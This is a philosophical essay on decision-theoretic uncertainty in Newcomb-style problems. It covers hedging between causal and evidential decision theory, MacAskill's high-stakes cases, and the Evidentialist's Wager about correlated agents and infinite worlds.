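An obvious way to set the weights is by how often each problem arises in real life. This makes sense for someone deciding which habits to acquire or teach, since she should care more about situations that people often face. If Newcomb cases are as rare as Ahmed believes, CDT and EDT will do almost equally well for most people. Greene's dissertation predicts that, given enough time and varied enough surroundings, people will move towards the norms that bring them success. Such a process would weight problems by how often they arise and how much they affect people. It would put no pressure on what people are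 disposed to do in Bomb, which nobody has ever faced.

However, the frequency with which decision problems actually arise is a poor basis for judging a theory of what is rational in every possible case. If these frequencies settled which theory was correct, a blackmailer could make EDT less rational by posting more letters, and an engineer could make it more rational by building a reliable predictor. Two people with the same beliefs and the same boxes in front of them could differ in rationality because they lived in different centuries, when other people faced different problems. That is strange, since those other problems don't affect what either of them should expect to find in the boxes.

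If we ignore how often decision problems actually occur, it is hard to find any way to weight them. There are infinitely many possible problems, and nobody has offered a principled way to say what share of them are Newcomb cases. We could weight problems by how likely an agent thinks she is to face them, but then we would be asking which theory it is best for her to adopt. CDT and EDT can disagree about that decision if someone has already predicted which theory she will adopt.

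Greene suspects that no theory does best in every fair test. He concludes only that the rational act in a given problem is the one recommended by a theory that does best in that problem. This avoids having to weigh Newcomb cases against lesion cases, but he still has to choose when the test of a single problem starts. If a test of Bomb starts before the prediction, almost every player who would take Left finds an empty box, and the few deaths hardly affect the average. If it starts when the player reads the note, everyone who takes Left dies. Greene starts the test when an agent can adopt a theory, while MacAskill judges the choice the player faces. Comparing averages can't tell us which of them is right, because we have to choose a starting point before we can calculate an average.

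## Letting the size of the payoffs tip an uncertain choice

Someone who can't settle which decision theory is right still has to decide how many boxes to take. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick observed that people's answers to Newcomb's problem change when the sums in the boxes change. Taking both boxes looks reckless when the transparent box holds one dollar, but so does leaving that box behind when it holds $700,000, even though EDT still favours one box by $100,000 with a 90% accurate predictor. CDT recommends two boxes in both versions and EDT recommends one, so neither theory explains why anyone would treat the versions differently.

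Nozick proposed giving weight to both CDT and EDT. A player would multiply the value that each theory assigns to an act by that theory's weight, add the two results, and choose the act with the higher total. The weights could stand for her uncertainty about which theory is correct, but Nozick preferred to call them "measures of the legitimate force of each principle" (quoted in MacAskill 2014, *Normative Uncertainty*). He thought that both theories were partly right, and that even someone with no doubts about rationality would have to balance them.

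MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, treats the weights as credences, an option that Nozick passed over. Each weight is how likely the player thinks a theory is to be correct. One theory may be entirely wrong, but she doesn't know which, so she hedges between them as she might between two weather forecasts.

MacAskill thinks that Nozick's version leaves too much unexplained. It treats both theories as having force of their own, but Nozick gave no method for working out how much force each has. If the weights are credences instead, it is clear where they come from and why we should add the weighted values together, since that is how people normally handle uncertainty.

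### The hedging rule

Let c be the player's credence in EDT, and suppose that she gives the rest, 1 − c, to CDT. The value of an act is then

c × (its value under EDT) + (1 − c) × (its value under CDT).

In the standard problem with a 90% accurate predictor, let p again be the chance that the million is already in the box.

- One-boxing: c × $900,000 + (1 − c) × (p × $1,000,000)
- Two-boxing: c × $101,000 + (1 − c) × (p × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

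The terms with p cancel, and one-boxing is ahead when

c × $799,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000,

which means when c is above 1/800, or 0.125%. A player who is 99% sure that CDT is right should still take one box, because by this rule it is worth $7,000 more. In general, with k in the transparent box, a prize of M and accuracy R, she should take one box when

c > k / ((2R − 1)M).

These figures treat every dollar as equally valuable. MacAskill says he would be roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,000,000. With a perfect predictor, the stakes for him are therefore about 99 times as high under EDT as under CDT. So he should take one box if his credence in EDT is above 1%.

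The rule guides the player's choice without settling which theory is true. She can take one box while thinking it is very probably a mistake, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance while expecting never to need it.

This makes polls of philosophers harder to interpret. The online post *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem* points out that "would you take one box?" and "does the best theory recommend one box?" are different questions. Of the 31 philosophers whose answers it quotes, 19 accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and 8 one-boxing. A reader who based her credences on that split would think CDT more likely to be right but, with the usual payoffs, would still take one box. So some one-boxers in any poll may be causal theorists who are hedging.

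### A million lives against a stick of gum

MacAskill sharpens Nozick's observation with two cases, each with a predictor who is never wrong. In High-Stakes Predictor I, the transparent box holds a stick of gum. The opaque box holds a wish that will save a million terminally ill children if the predictor foresaw one-boxing, and nothing otherwise. The stakes are a million lives under EDT and a stick of gum under CDT. MacAskill thinks anyone who takes both boxes has clearly chosen wrongly.

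In High-Stakes Predictor II, the transparent box holds the wish that saves a million children. The opaque box holds a second such wish and the gum if the predictor foresaw one-boxing, and nothing otherwise. One-boxers save a million children and get the gum, while two-boxers save a million and get no gum, so under EDT only a stick of gum is at stake. Under CDT a million lives are at stake, because also taking the transparent box saves another million children whatever the opaque box holds. MacAskill thinks taking one box here is clearly wrong. The hedging rule recommends one box in the first case given even a small credence in EDT, and two boxes in this one given even a small credence in CDT.

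Yudkowsky offered another explanation in the comments on wdmacaskill (2013), *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, a forum post in which MacAskill outlined his theory. He thinks that readers can't really imagine being certain that the predictor is perfect. If the predictor in High-Stakes Predictor II is wrong once in a million times, a one-boxer saves about two fewer children on average than a two-boxer, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes and there is no conflict left to hedge.

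MacAskill responds to this kind of explanation in his thesis by saying that his judgements would stay the same if ten thousand children's lives replaced the gum. This reply is weaker than it seems because, with that change, the accuracy formula for Newcomb's problem implies that EDT would recommend one box in High-Stakes Predictor II only if the predictor were right more than about 99.5% of the time. A reader with a 1% doubt about the predictor would take both boxes under either theory.

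A similar doubt could explain the answer to High-Stakes Predictor I. Schmidtz and Wright hold that a player who knows her choice has no influence on what the opaque box contains should take both boxes, but one who can't rule out some influence has reason to take only the opaque box. With ten thousand lives in the transparent box, CDT recommends one-boxing if the player thinks there is even slightly more than a 1% chance that her choice somehow fills the opaque box.

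People do seem to have such suspicions. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two experiments. In the first, most participants took one box. In the second, which did more to rule out the idea that the choice might affect the earlier prediction, most took both. The paper suggests that the better an experiment excludes backwards causation, the more people take both boxes.

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) report in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that they and some coauthors tested directly whether choices follow the stakes. People were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT. Hedging could explain this result, but so could a lingering doubt about causes, because a bigger prize makes a small doubt matter more. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to measure what each participant believed about the predictor and then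 vary the payoffs.

### When one theory doesn't care

Two other cases from MacAskill and colleagues don't depend on comparing large stakes with small ones. In Almost Equal Amounts, the transparent box holds $980,000, the opaque box may hold $1,000,000, and the predictor is 99% accurate. Both acts are worth $990,000 according to EDT, while taking both boxes is worth $980,000 more than taking one according to CDT. Someone with 90% credence in EDT therefore loses nothing by taking both boxes if EDT is right, but loses $980,000 by taking only one if CDT is right.

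In Empty Box, the box that normally holds the sure sum is known to be empty. CDT ranks one-boxing and two-boxing equally, since taking an empty box as well doesn't change the payoff. Under EDT, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of $10,000. Even someone with 90% credence in CDT seems to have every reason to take one box.

| Case | Stakes for EDT | Stakes for CDT | Take one box if credence in EDT is |
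|---|---|---|---|
| Standard problem, 90% accuracy | $799,000 | $1,000 | Above 0.125% |
| High-Stakes Predictor I | A million lives, less the gum | Gum | Above practically 0% |
| High-Stakes Predictor II | Gum | A million lives | Above practically 100% |
| Almost Equal Amounts | $0 | $980,000 | Never |
| Empty Box | $980,000 | $0 | Above 0% |

EDT doesn't explain why a player should take both boxes in Almost Equal Amounts, and CDT doesn't explain why she should take one in Empty Box. Hedging explains both choices, but so would the much weaker rule of following CDT whenever it ranks one option higher and using EDT only to break ties. A player who used that rule would still take both boxes in the standard problem. MacAskill and colleagues accept that cases of this kind support only the claim that uncertainty about decision theories matters in some way. Their argument for hedging rests on the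 cases with unequal stakes.

They give another argument of the weaker kind. A player faces a transparent box with one dose of a cure for a fatal disease and an opaque box with ten doses or nothing. Before she chooses, a time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000 that proves to everyone's satisfaction which decision theory is correct. Reading it costs $5, and she will forget what it said afterwards.

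Under EDT, buying the book and then taking one box is $5 worse than just taking one box, and under CDT, buying it and then taking both boxes is $5 worse than just taking both. So if she ought simply to follow the correct theory, she ought not to buy the book, whichever theory is correct. Yet refusing to spend $5 with lives at stake seems reckless.

We can use the hedging rule to value the book. Suppose the predictor is perfect and her credence in EDT is 25%. The stakes are nine lives under EDT and one under CDT, so without the book she should take one box. There is a 75% chance that this is a mistake, which would lose one life. The book is therefore worth three-quarters of a life to her.

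### The Smoking Lesion and the Psychopath Button

MacAskill claims, more ambitiously, that hedging explains the best-known intuitions against each theory. The usual case against EDT is the Smoking Lesion, where almost everyone thinks the agent should smoke. A comparable case against CDT is the Psychopath Button, which Andy Egan published in 2007. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be better without them, and he is almost certain that he isn't one. But he is fairly confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

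Under CDT, Paul should press, because pressing can't turn him into a psychopath and he thinks he probably isn't one already. Under EDT, he shouldn't, because pressing would be strong evidence that he is a psychopath and that the button will kill him. Most people agree with EDT here.

To compare the stakes, MacAskill asks what risk of causing the bad outcome the agent would accept to get the benefit. He imagines that a typical smoker would still smoke if it gave her a 1% chance of moving into the group at high risk of cancer, and would become indifferent at around 10%. So the stakes in the Smoking Lesion are only about ten times as high for EDT as for CDT. But Paul would surely refuse to kill all psychopaths by a method that gave him a 1% chance of dying, so his ratio is above the 99 to 1 that MacAskill gave for Newcomb's problem.

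The hedging rule favours smoking at a ratio of 10 to 1 if the agent's credence in EDT is below about 9%. At 99 to 1, it favours one-boxing if her credence is above 1%. Someone with a 5% credence in EDT should therefore smoke, take one box, and not press the button. These choices match a common set of answers and don't require a new decision theory.

If this explanation is right, changing the stakes should reverse the answers. In one variation, the lesion makes people burst into flames on their thirty-fifth birthday and die after hours of agony. Susan will be 35 tomorrow and has a slight, whimsical wish for a cigarette. MacAskill thinks she clearly shouldn't smoke, even though smoking doesn't cause the fire. In another variation, it is 1890, and pressing the button will kill the infant Hitler and one other psychopath, who may be Paul. Paul will die of an illness within hours anyway and only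 mildly prefers living those hours to Hitler's death. MacAskill thinks Paul should press it.

Some causal theorists told MacAskill that Susan should smoke, and he suspects that their theory has influenced their judgement. They could suspect the same of him. His ratios are also guesses about what imaginary people would accept, and hedging fits people's intuitions less well when a case states its own figures. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the Smoking Lesion, the stakes are 979 times as high for EDT as for CDT. Under the hedging rule, anyone with more than about 0.1% credence in EDT should refuse to smoke, yet refusing still looks silly to most people. A defender of hedging could reply that the tickle defence works, so EDT recommends smoking too. But then the two theories don't conflict in the Smoking Lesion, and hedging isn't needed to explain people's intuitions about it.

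James Joyce has a causal explanation of the Psychopath Button. Pressing looks worse to Paul as he comes to expect that he will press, because this is evidence that he is a psychopath, and better as he comes to expect that he won't. His beliefs settle at a point where both acts have the same causal value. MacAskill objects that this tie implies either choice is fine, while most people think pressing would be a mistake. He adds that the explanation fails if the button is wired to Paul's brain so that the psychopaths die the moment he begins to intend to press, since his beliefs then have no time to settle. His first objection seems the stronger, because a tie doesn't explain why pressing looks foolish.

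### Does hedging favour the causal side?

With the usual sums, hedging recommends one-boxing, as EDT does, but MacAskill thinks hedging weakens the case for EDT. If a 2% credence in EDT is enough to make one-boxing sensible, the intuition that one should one-box supports no more than a small credence in EDT. A fairer test would make the stakes equal, as in this version with a perfect predictor.

| | Money in both boxes | Money in one box only |
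|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $20 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $30 | $10 |

One-boxers get $20 and two-boxers $10, so the stakes are $10 for EDT. They are also $10 for CDT. MacAskill, who says he used to be a "stark-raving one-boxer", feels almost no pull towards taking one box here. He begins to feel it when the opaque box might hold twenty times as much as the transparent one. Under the hedging rule, that ratio corresponds to a 5% credence in EDT.

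This is a good criticism of anyone who supports EDT by citing the appeal of one-boxing when a million dollars is at stake. It doesn't apply to people who accept EDT because of an argument, and one philosopher's reaction to a $20 prize is weak evidence of how other people would react. The same reasoning weakens intuitions for CDT when the stakes heavily favour it.

MacAskill also uses hedging to argue against the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. He distinguishes a causal way of hedging from an evidential one. In the causal way, the player keeps her credences in the theories fixed as she compares acts. In the evidential way, she assesses each act using the credences she would have after doing it. The two differ only if her choice is evidence about which theory is correct.

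In his example, Sophie thinks that what typical people do in Newcomb cases is a guide to the truth, and that she is typical. Her transparent box will save 1 million lives, and her opaque box will save 2 million or none. She has 51% credence in EDT and is almost certain that the opaque box is full, though taking both boxes would make her almost certain that it was empty. EDT values one-boxing at 2 million lives and two-boxing at 1 million, while CDT values one-boxing at 2 million and two-boxing at 3 million. The causal way of hedging uses her present credences, which make one-boxing worth 2 million lives and two-boxing 1.98 million, so it recommends taking one box. The evidential way uses the credences she would have after each choice. Taking both boxes would raise her credence in CDT to 60%, which makes two-boxing worth 2.2 million lives, so the evidential way recommends taking both.

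People who hedge in the evidential way will then usually save one million lives, while those who hedge in the causal way save two million. MacAskill concludes that evidential reasoning can also make its followers foreseeably do worse when they are uncertain about decision theories. He thinks it would be odd to reason causally about theories and evidentially about boxes, so he counts this as some evidence against EDT. The evidence is weak, because the example needs someone who learns about the nature of rationality by watching her own hand move, and because the disputes about betting on baseball and buying boxes show how easily either side can construct a case in which the other ends up poorer.

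### In what sense should anyone hedge?

Hedging can recommend an act that is wrong according to every theory the player takes seriously. At Toby Ord's suggestion, MacAskill combined the High-Stakes cases into a single choice. The player gets both opaque boxes in any case and decides whether to add the gum, the transparent wish, both or neither. EDT recommends adding neither, CDT recommends adding both, and the hedging rule recommends adding the wish but not the gum. If she hedges, she loses a stick of gum under either theory, but if she follows one theory and the other is right, a million lives are lost.

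MacAskill compares this to a doctor whose patient has one of two equally likely diseases. One drug cures the first disease but kills anyone who has the second, and another drug does the reverse. A third almost completely cures either disease. The doctor should give the third, although she knows that one of the others would be better. In one sense of "ought" she ought to give whichever drug is actually best, and in another she ought to act sensibly given what she doesn't know. MacAskill thinks that decision theory also needs both senses, and that Nozick's view allows only one, on which adding just the wish is simply correct. Nozick could answer that this begs the question, since he denied that either theory was the whole truth.

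MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with the doctor. Philosophers who recommend hedging between moral theories usually say that the correct theory determines what is morally right, and that hedging is rational for someone who doesn't know which theory is correct. CDT and EDT are already theories of what is rational, so it is unclear what kind of "ought" the hedging rule uses. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that, for someone trying to do good, "bring about the best results" combined with CDT and the same aim combined with EDT could count as two moral theories, in which case the usual distinction would apply. As they admit, this doesn't work for every case, and a selfish player who just wants the money is an exception.

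Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, thinks that the search for a theory of choice under this kind of uncertainty is doomed. One of his reasons is that some ordinary facts are impossible to find out, so ignorance of them excuses a bad choice, whereas anyone who reasons well enough can in principle work out what they ought to do. If he is right, the doctor has an excuse that a confused decision theorist lacks. But the confused theorist still needs a way to choose. Decision theorists have argued about Newcomb's problem since 1969, and a player facing the two boxes has to choose before they settle it.

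She could act on whichever theory she thinks most likely, a rule called My Favourite Theory. This avoids comparing the stakes under different theories, and doubts about such comparisons are the main reason people resist hedging in ethics. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the comparison is easier in decision theory, because CDT and EDT can use the same values for outcomes. Under My Favourite Theory, however, a player who is 51% confident in CDT would follow it in High-Stakes Predictor I and take the gum. The rule's verdict also depends on how she counts theories. If she divides a 60% credence in CDT equally among three versions of it, EDT becomes her favourite with 40%, although she should take both boxes under all three versions. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue against the rule and for weighing theories by credence and stakes whenever possible.

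### Uncertainty about how to hedge

A player who is unsure about CDT and EDT should presumably also be unsure about the hedging rule. She might give some credence to My Favourite Theory and divide the rest between causal and evidential hedging. She then needs a further rule to choose among these, and she will be unsure about that one too. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge. They assume it has a solution but don't offer one. A commenter on wdmacaskill's post said that Nozick doesn't face the regress because his weights don't represent uncertainty, but this is true only for someone certain that Nozick's theory is correct.

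In his thesis, MacAskill gives two replies. The first is that the objection would also rule out ordinary decision theory. If it is arbitrary to consider uncertainty about theories but not about how to hedge, it is equally arbitrary to consider uncertainty about what is in the boxes but not about theories. The only stopping point that isn't arbitrary would be to ignore all uncertainty and tell people to do whatever will in fact turn out best, which doesn't help anyone who has to choose between the boxes.

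The second reply is that the levels often agree. Causal and evidential hedging give different advice only in strange cases such as Sophie's, so someone unsure which to use usually still knows what to do. MacAskill gives an example where this reply fails. A player has 18/23 credence in a risk-neutral way of hedging, which averages values in the usual way, and 5/23 in a risk-averse way, which takes the square root of each value before averaging. Her options have the following values under each way of hedging.

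| | Risk-neutral (18/23) | Risk-averse (5/23) |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 0 |
| Option B | 0 | 4 |

At the next level she has to weigh these values, using the same credences in the same two methods. The risk-neutral average is 18/23 for A and 20/23 for B, so that method now favours B. With square roots, A still gets 18/23 but B gets only 10/23, so the risk-averse method now favours A, by a margin four times as large. This is the same table with A and B swapped, and the recommendation changes again at every later level.

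MacAskill responds that in such a case there is no fact about which option is most rational. That seems acceptable for a puzzle designed to oscillate. My Favourite Theory is a bigger problem, because it recommends against hedging in exactly the cases where hedging matters. A player with substantial credence in it can't assume that the higher levels will agree.

### Very small credences

Because the hedging rule multiplies each theory's stakes by the player's credence in it, a theory that she considers almost certainly false can determine her choice. With a 90% accurate predictor and a prize of $1 billion, the rule recommends taking one box if her credence in EDT is above about one in 800,000. Whoever sets the prize can make this threshold as low as he likes by offering more money.

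In his comments on the forum post, Yudkowsky connected this to Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. If the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it, even if there is only a tiny chance that he is honest. Yudkowsky asked whether someone who hedges would be vulnerable to this trick as long as at least one of her theories was. Even if she were nearly sure that people should ignore tiny chances of enormous rewards, she might have to pay, because the stakes would be far higher under the theory that favors paying.

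wdmacaskill replied that this is a general problem for attempts to take account of uncertainty about what one ought to do. If the right answer to the mugger is to put an upper limit on how much any outcome can count, he said, the hedging rule should have such a limit too, and so should the rules above it. The limit would have to be high enough for a million lives to outweigh a stick of gum at a small credence, and low enough to defeat the mugger. It would also affect how much a player gains by hedging in the first place, since a prize above the limit can't raise the stakes for EDT any further.

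## The argument from many similar choosers

In the previous examples, a very small credence in EDT could decide the choice only if the prize in the opaque box was enormous. MacAskill and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist doesn't need an enormous prize, because the universe probably contains many other people who choose as she does. If her choice is evidence about theirs, under EDT she should count the good they will do as well as her own, but under CDT she should ignore it because she can't affect what they do. These correlated agents therefore raise the stakes for EDT but not for CDT. So an altruist who hedges should usually follow EDT, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be right.

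### Moral Newcomb

Their example, Moral Newcomb, uses the boxes from the story about the book from the year 10,000, with one sure dose of a cure in the transparent box and ten doses or nothing in the opaque one. With a 99% accurate predictor, EDT values the two acts as follows:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1 lives

The stakes are 8.8 lives for EDT and one life for CDT.

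Suppose that the player has 10% credence in EDT and 90% in CDT, and is the only person who will ever face such a choice. Under the hedging rule, one-boxing gets 0.1 × 8.8 = 0.88 lives from EDT and two-boxing gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 from CDT, so two-boxing narrowly wins. Now suppose a stranger in another galaxy faces the same boxes and is certain to choose as she does. One-boxing is now evidence that two people will each save 9.9 lives, so the stakes for EDT double from 8.8 to 17.6, while those for CDT stay at 1. One-boxing now wins by 1.76 to 0.90.

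The correlation can be much weaker than this. Let N be the number of other people who face the same choice, and let d be how much more likely each of them is to take one box if she does than if she doesn't. The stakes for EDT are then 8.8 × (1 + Nd). The table shows how many other people are needed to make the two sides equal or to favor one-boxing.

| Credence in EDT | Stakes for EDT must rise by a factor of | Others needed if they always choose as she does | Others needed if d is one percentage point |
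|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.02 | 1 | 3 |
| 1% | 11.25 | 11 | About 1,025 |
| 0.1% | 113.5 | 113 | About 11,250 |
| One in a million | About 113,600 | About 113,600 | About 11.4 million |

MacAskill and colleagues calculate that about a thousand strangers, each barely more likely to take one box if the player does, are enough to outweigh 99% confidence in CDT when the player's remaining 1% credence is in EDT.

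### Adding up lives from two theories

The hedging rule adds lives as EDT counts them to lives as CDT counts them, and someone might doubt that the two counts are comparable. Moral theories raise a well-known problem of this kind. Suppose that pushing a man off a footbridge would stop a trolley from killing five people. Someone torn between judging acts by their results and accepting a rule against killing has no obvious way to tell under which theory more is at stake.

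MacAskill and colleagues think decision theories are much easier to compare. Both tell an agent to maximise expected value, and they differ only in the probabilities they use:

- EDT: Σ P(O | A) × V(O)
- CDT: Σ P(A ⇒ O) × V(O)

Here A is an act, O is a possible outcome, V is the outcome's value, and P(A ⇒ O) is the probability that O would happen if the agent did A. A decision theory is a rule for how to act on her values but not for what to value, so V should be the same in both sums. If she takes her values from a moral theory, V is how good each outcome is according to that theory.

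Some decision theorists prefer to derive V from an agent's preferences. That looks awkward here because nobody's preferences can fit both EDT and CDT. MacAskill and colleagues address this with a theorem of Joyce's about preferences under suppositions, such as preferring a walk supposing that it is sunny. The agent's preferences under a single supposition are enough to fix V, so MacAskill and colleagues use a tautology, a statement that is true whatever happens. Supposing a tautology gives the agent no news and causes nothing, so EDT and CDT yield the same V.

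This method may unfairly favour EDT. MacAskill and colleagues compare the case to that of total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by the mean. Suppose we put these two theories on a common scale by assuming that they have equal stakes in a world with one inhabitant. In a world with n inhabitants, giving everyone one more unit of wellbeing then matters n times as much on the total view as on the average view. A person who hedged between the theories would nearly always follow the total view, and some philosophers reject this way of comparing them for that reason. A shared V may give EDT the same advantage in a universe full of correlated agents.

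They answer with a case called Evil Twin. The transparent box holds $10,000 for an effective charity, and the opaque box holds $20,000 or nothing. The player's evil twin faces the same problem with half the money and always chooses as she does. He gives his winnings to an "anti-charity", where each dollar cancels out a dollar given to the charity. With a 99% accurate predictor, on EDT her one-boxing is worth $19,800 and her two-boxing $10,200, a difference of $9,600. But one-boxing is also evidence that her twin will do $4,800 more harm. The stakes for EDT are therefore $4,800, while for CDT they are still $10,000. With these stakes, she should take one box only if her credence in EDT is above about 68%.

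Evil Twin shows that correlated agents can lower the stakes for EDT, whereas extra people never lower the stakes for total utilitarianism in the analogy. This reply is weaker than it looks, because MacAskill and colleagues also say that such cases are "few and far between", so a hedging altruist would still follow EDT nearly all the time. A better reply is that total and average utilitarians disagree about how good outcomes are, while followers of EDT and CDT can agree exactly about how good it is for a thousand strangers to be cured. They can disagree only about whether the player should treat her choice as relevant to the strangers' being cured, so it is hard to see what would justify counting a life for less in one theory's sum than in the other's.

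### How similar and how numerous

The argument works only if some other people's choices are correlated with the player's even after she has taken account of what she knows about herself. The tickle defence might seem to rule this out, because she can notice her desires before she chooses. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, replies that people with similar desires also tend to respond to them in similar ways. Choosing shows her how she responds to her desires, so her choice is further evidence about the others.

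However, she may already know a lot about how people like her respond. Neal's figures for his two embezzlers imply that after someone has seen n similar choices, split evenly between the two options, her own choice shifts the probability for another person by about 1/(n + 1). If she has seen a thousand, d is only about a tenth of a percentage point. But the total effect is N times as large, so at 1% credence in EDT, one-boxing still wins if the choosers she hasn't observed outnumber those she has by a little more than ten to one. Experience that removes the conflict between the theories for a selfish embezzler with one partner can therefore leave it in place for an altruist considering a million strangers.

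MacAskill and colleagues take their estimates of the number of people from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He calculated that the Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ more human lives of normal length. The figure is 10³⁴ years of life if people spread beyond the Earth, and 10⁵⁴ years if most life becomes digital. The argument requires a thousand correlated agents, which is small compared with these numbers.

The argument depends, however, on how many of these people will face a problem like Moral Newcomb, and Newcomb cases may be very rare. If one person in a trillion ever faces one, 10¹⁶ lives would include 10,000 such people. If d is one percentage point, the stakes for EDT then rise by a factor of 101, which is more than enough for someone with 1% credence in EDT. If d is a tenth of a point, they rise by a factor of 11, which is just too little. And nobody knows whether humanity will last long enough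 to produce 10¹⁶ more lives. MacAskill and colleagues admit that people can reasonably disagree about the numbers. They add that anyone who objects only to the numbers has already accepted the surprising claim that beliefs about people in the distant future bear on how many boxes to take today.

### People who choose the opposite

Some agents might be anti-correlated with the player, so that her taking one box is evidence that they won't. Each such agent cancels out a correlated one. If the two groups were equally large, counting the player among the correlated agents, EDT would rank one-boxing and two-boxing equally, and the choice would depend on CDT alone. If anti-correlated agents were a large majority, EDT would recommend two-boxing, because two-boxing would be evidence that most agents were taking one box.

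MacAskill and colleagues give two reasons not to worry. First, by ordinary induction, the player should expect others to resemble her unless she has grounds for thinking that she is peculiar. Wilkinson agrees, since a person surrounded by agents who tended to do the opposite would be in a surprisingly special position. Second, MacAskill and colleagues argue that an exact balance between agents who resemble her and agents who tend to do the opposite would be a striking coincidence. One group is almost certainly larger, they say, and in a large population the difference will make the stakes for EDT enormous, whichever group is larger.

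The appeal to coincidence doesn't work on its own. Suppose the choices of a million others are each linked to the player's by one percentage point, 51% of them positively and 49% negatively. If she knows this, the links add as much to the expected effect of her choice as 200 perfect copies of her would, and the stakes for EDT rise by a factor of 201. But if she thinks it equally likely that the 51% are negatively linked, the two possibilities cancel out and the stakes return to 8.8 lives. EDT works from her evidence, so even a large imbalance doesn't affect its recommendation if she can't predict the direction. If she is 60% confident that the majority is positively linked, the factor is 41, which is enough at 1% credence in EDT. The argument therefore depends on the induction, but it doesn't require much confidence in it.

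Evil twins, who reason as the player does but want the opposite of what she wants, are harder to dismiss than anti-correlated agents. An agent who tended to do the opposite of whatever careful reasoning recommended would fare badly, so natural selection should make such agents scarce. It is less obvious that selection works against evil twins. Many people who study AI accept the "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The player's one-boxing might then be evidence of as much harm as good.

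Under EDT, her choice should not depend on which kind of twin she finds to be more common. If she learns that most of her twins share her values, her evil twins, doing the same research, learn that they are outnumbered. They no longer have the same evidence as she does, so her choice is much weaker evidence about theirs. Each group's choices are then mainly evidence about its own members, and one-boxing is good news for both groups.

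The player also has reasons to expect a majority of good twins from the start. She knows of at least one agent with her values and way of deciding, herself. Evolution probably favours some values over others, including a preference for happiness over suffering. People who share values may also tend to decide in similar ways. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He mainly discusses the related idea that a follower of EDT should compromise with the differing values of distant agents who decide as she does. He doubts that this idea can guide the actions of humans or early AI systems. His model would weaken the case for such compromises but strengthen the Wager, because fewer of the player's correlates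 would be evil twins.

### If the universe is infinite

Several leading cosmological theories imply that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many copies of every person. That seems to guarantee enough correlated agents. But under the standard rules for infinite quantities, infinitely many people who find ten doses each have no more doses in total than infinitely many people who find one each, so EDT would be indifferent between the two acts.

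To avoid this, MacAskill and colleagues use a principle that Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed in 1997. One world is better than another if it contains more value within every sufficiently large region of space and time around the player. Arntzenius later applied the same test to acts by using the expected value in each region. As the region grows, it includes more of the player's correlates, so the stakes for EDT grow without limit, while the stakes for CDT remain one life. On this principle, any credence in EDT above zero is enough to make one-boxing right. It also no longer matters whether a life counts equally in both sums, since no finite rate of exchange between the theories could make up the difference.

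A serious problem for the principle is that it conflicts with Pareto, which implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both. If people were moved around so that everyone whom anti-correlated agents save lived nearer to the player than anyone whom correlated agents save, nobody would be better or worse off. But the regions would then fill up first with people saved by anti-correlated agents, and the principle would favour taking two boxes. Amanda Askell has shown that those who keep Pareto, along with some other plausible assumptions, must accept that many infinite worlds can't be ranked against each other. MacAskill and colleagues therefore conclude only that anyone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably hold a view that supports the Wager.

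That leaves a gap in the argument where it matters most. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) cites the Wager as a reason to take correlated agents into account given any nonzero credence in EDT. It notes that a universe big enough to contain these agents is most likely infinite, but its mathematical model covers only a finite universe. In an infinite one, a player who keeps Pareto may be unable to say that one-boxing is better, even if she is certain of EDT.

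Few philosophers have discussed the Wager in print. The PhilArchive entry for the article by MacAskill and colleagues lists two works that cite it, neither of them a dedicated reply. *Infinite Aggregation and Risk* (2023) concerns infinite value. Baker's *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (2024) criticises the rule of weighing moral theories by credence and stakes. The rule already has trouble with tiny credences, as in Pascal's Mugging, and a theory with infinite stakes can dominate it completely. If two theories disagree about which options are infinitely good and which infinitely bad, the rule may give no answer. Baker argues that putting an upper limit on value doesn't help, because a person who is really uncertain must give some credence to theories without one.

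This objection applies to the infinite version of the Wager, in which a one-in-a-trillion credence in EDT outweighs near-certainty in CDT. It has less force against the finite version, because someone who has 1% credence in EDT and whose choice is weakly correlated with the choices of a thousand strangers isn't betting on a tiny probability of an astronomical reward.

### Does EDT deserve any credence?

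A critic could instead reject the first step and give EDT no credence, because it recommends paying in XOR Blackmail, which almost everyone finds absurd, and one clearly wrong answer is enough to refute a theory. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) defend Lewis's charge that EDT tells people to manage the news they receive and so "commends the ostrich as rational". They think EDT is flawed, but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show this, since other theories, including FDT, also recommend one-boxing.

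*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) presents a problem that bears more directly on the Wager. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The original version exploits an agent whose memory is erased between bets, but the same bets work against two agents with intact memories who can't communicate and are both trying to maximise one joint account. The paper suggests that evidential theorists might restrict their theory to cases where a choice isn't evidence about similar choices by the same agent or a similar one. That could save EDT's advice about an ordinary predictor, but it wouldn't help the Wager, which is about similar agents who all want to maximise the same total.

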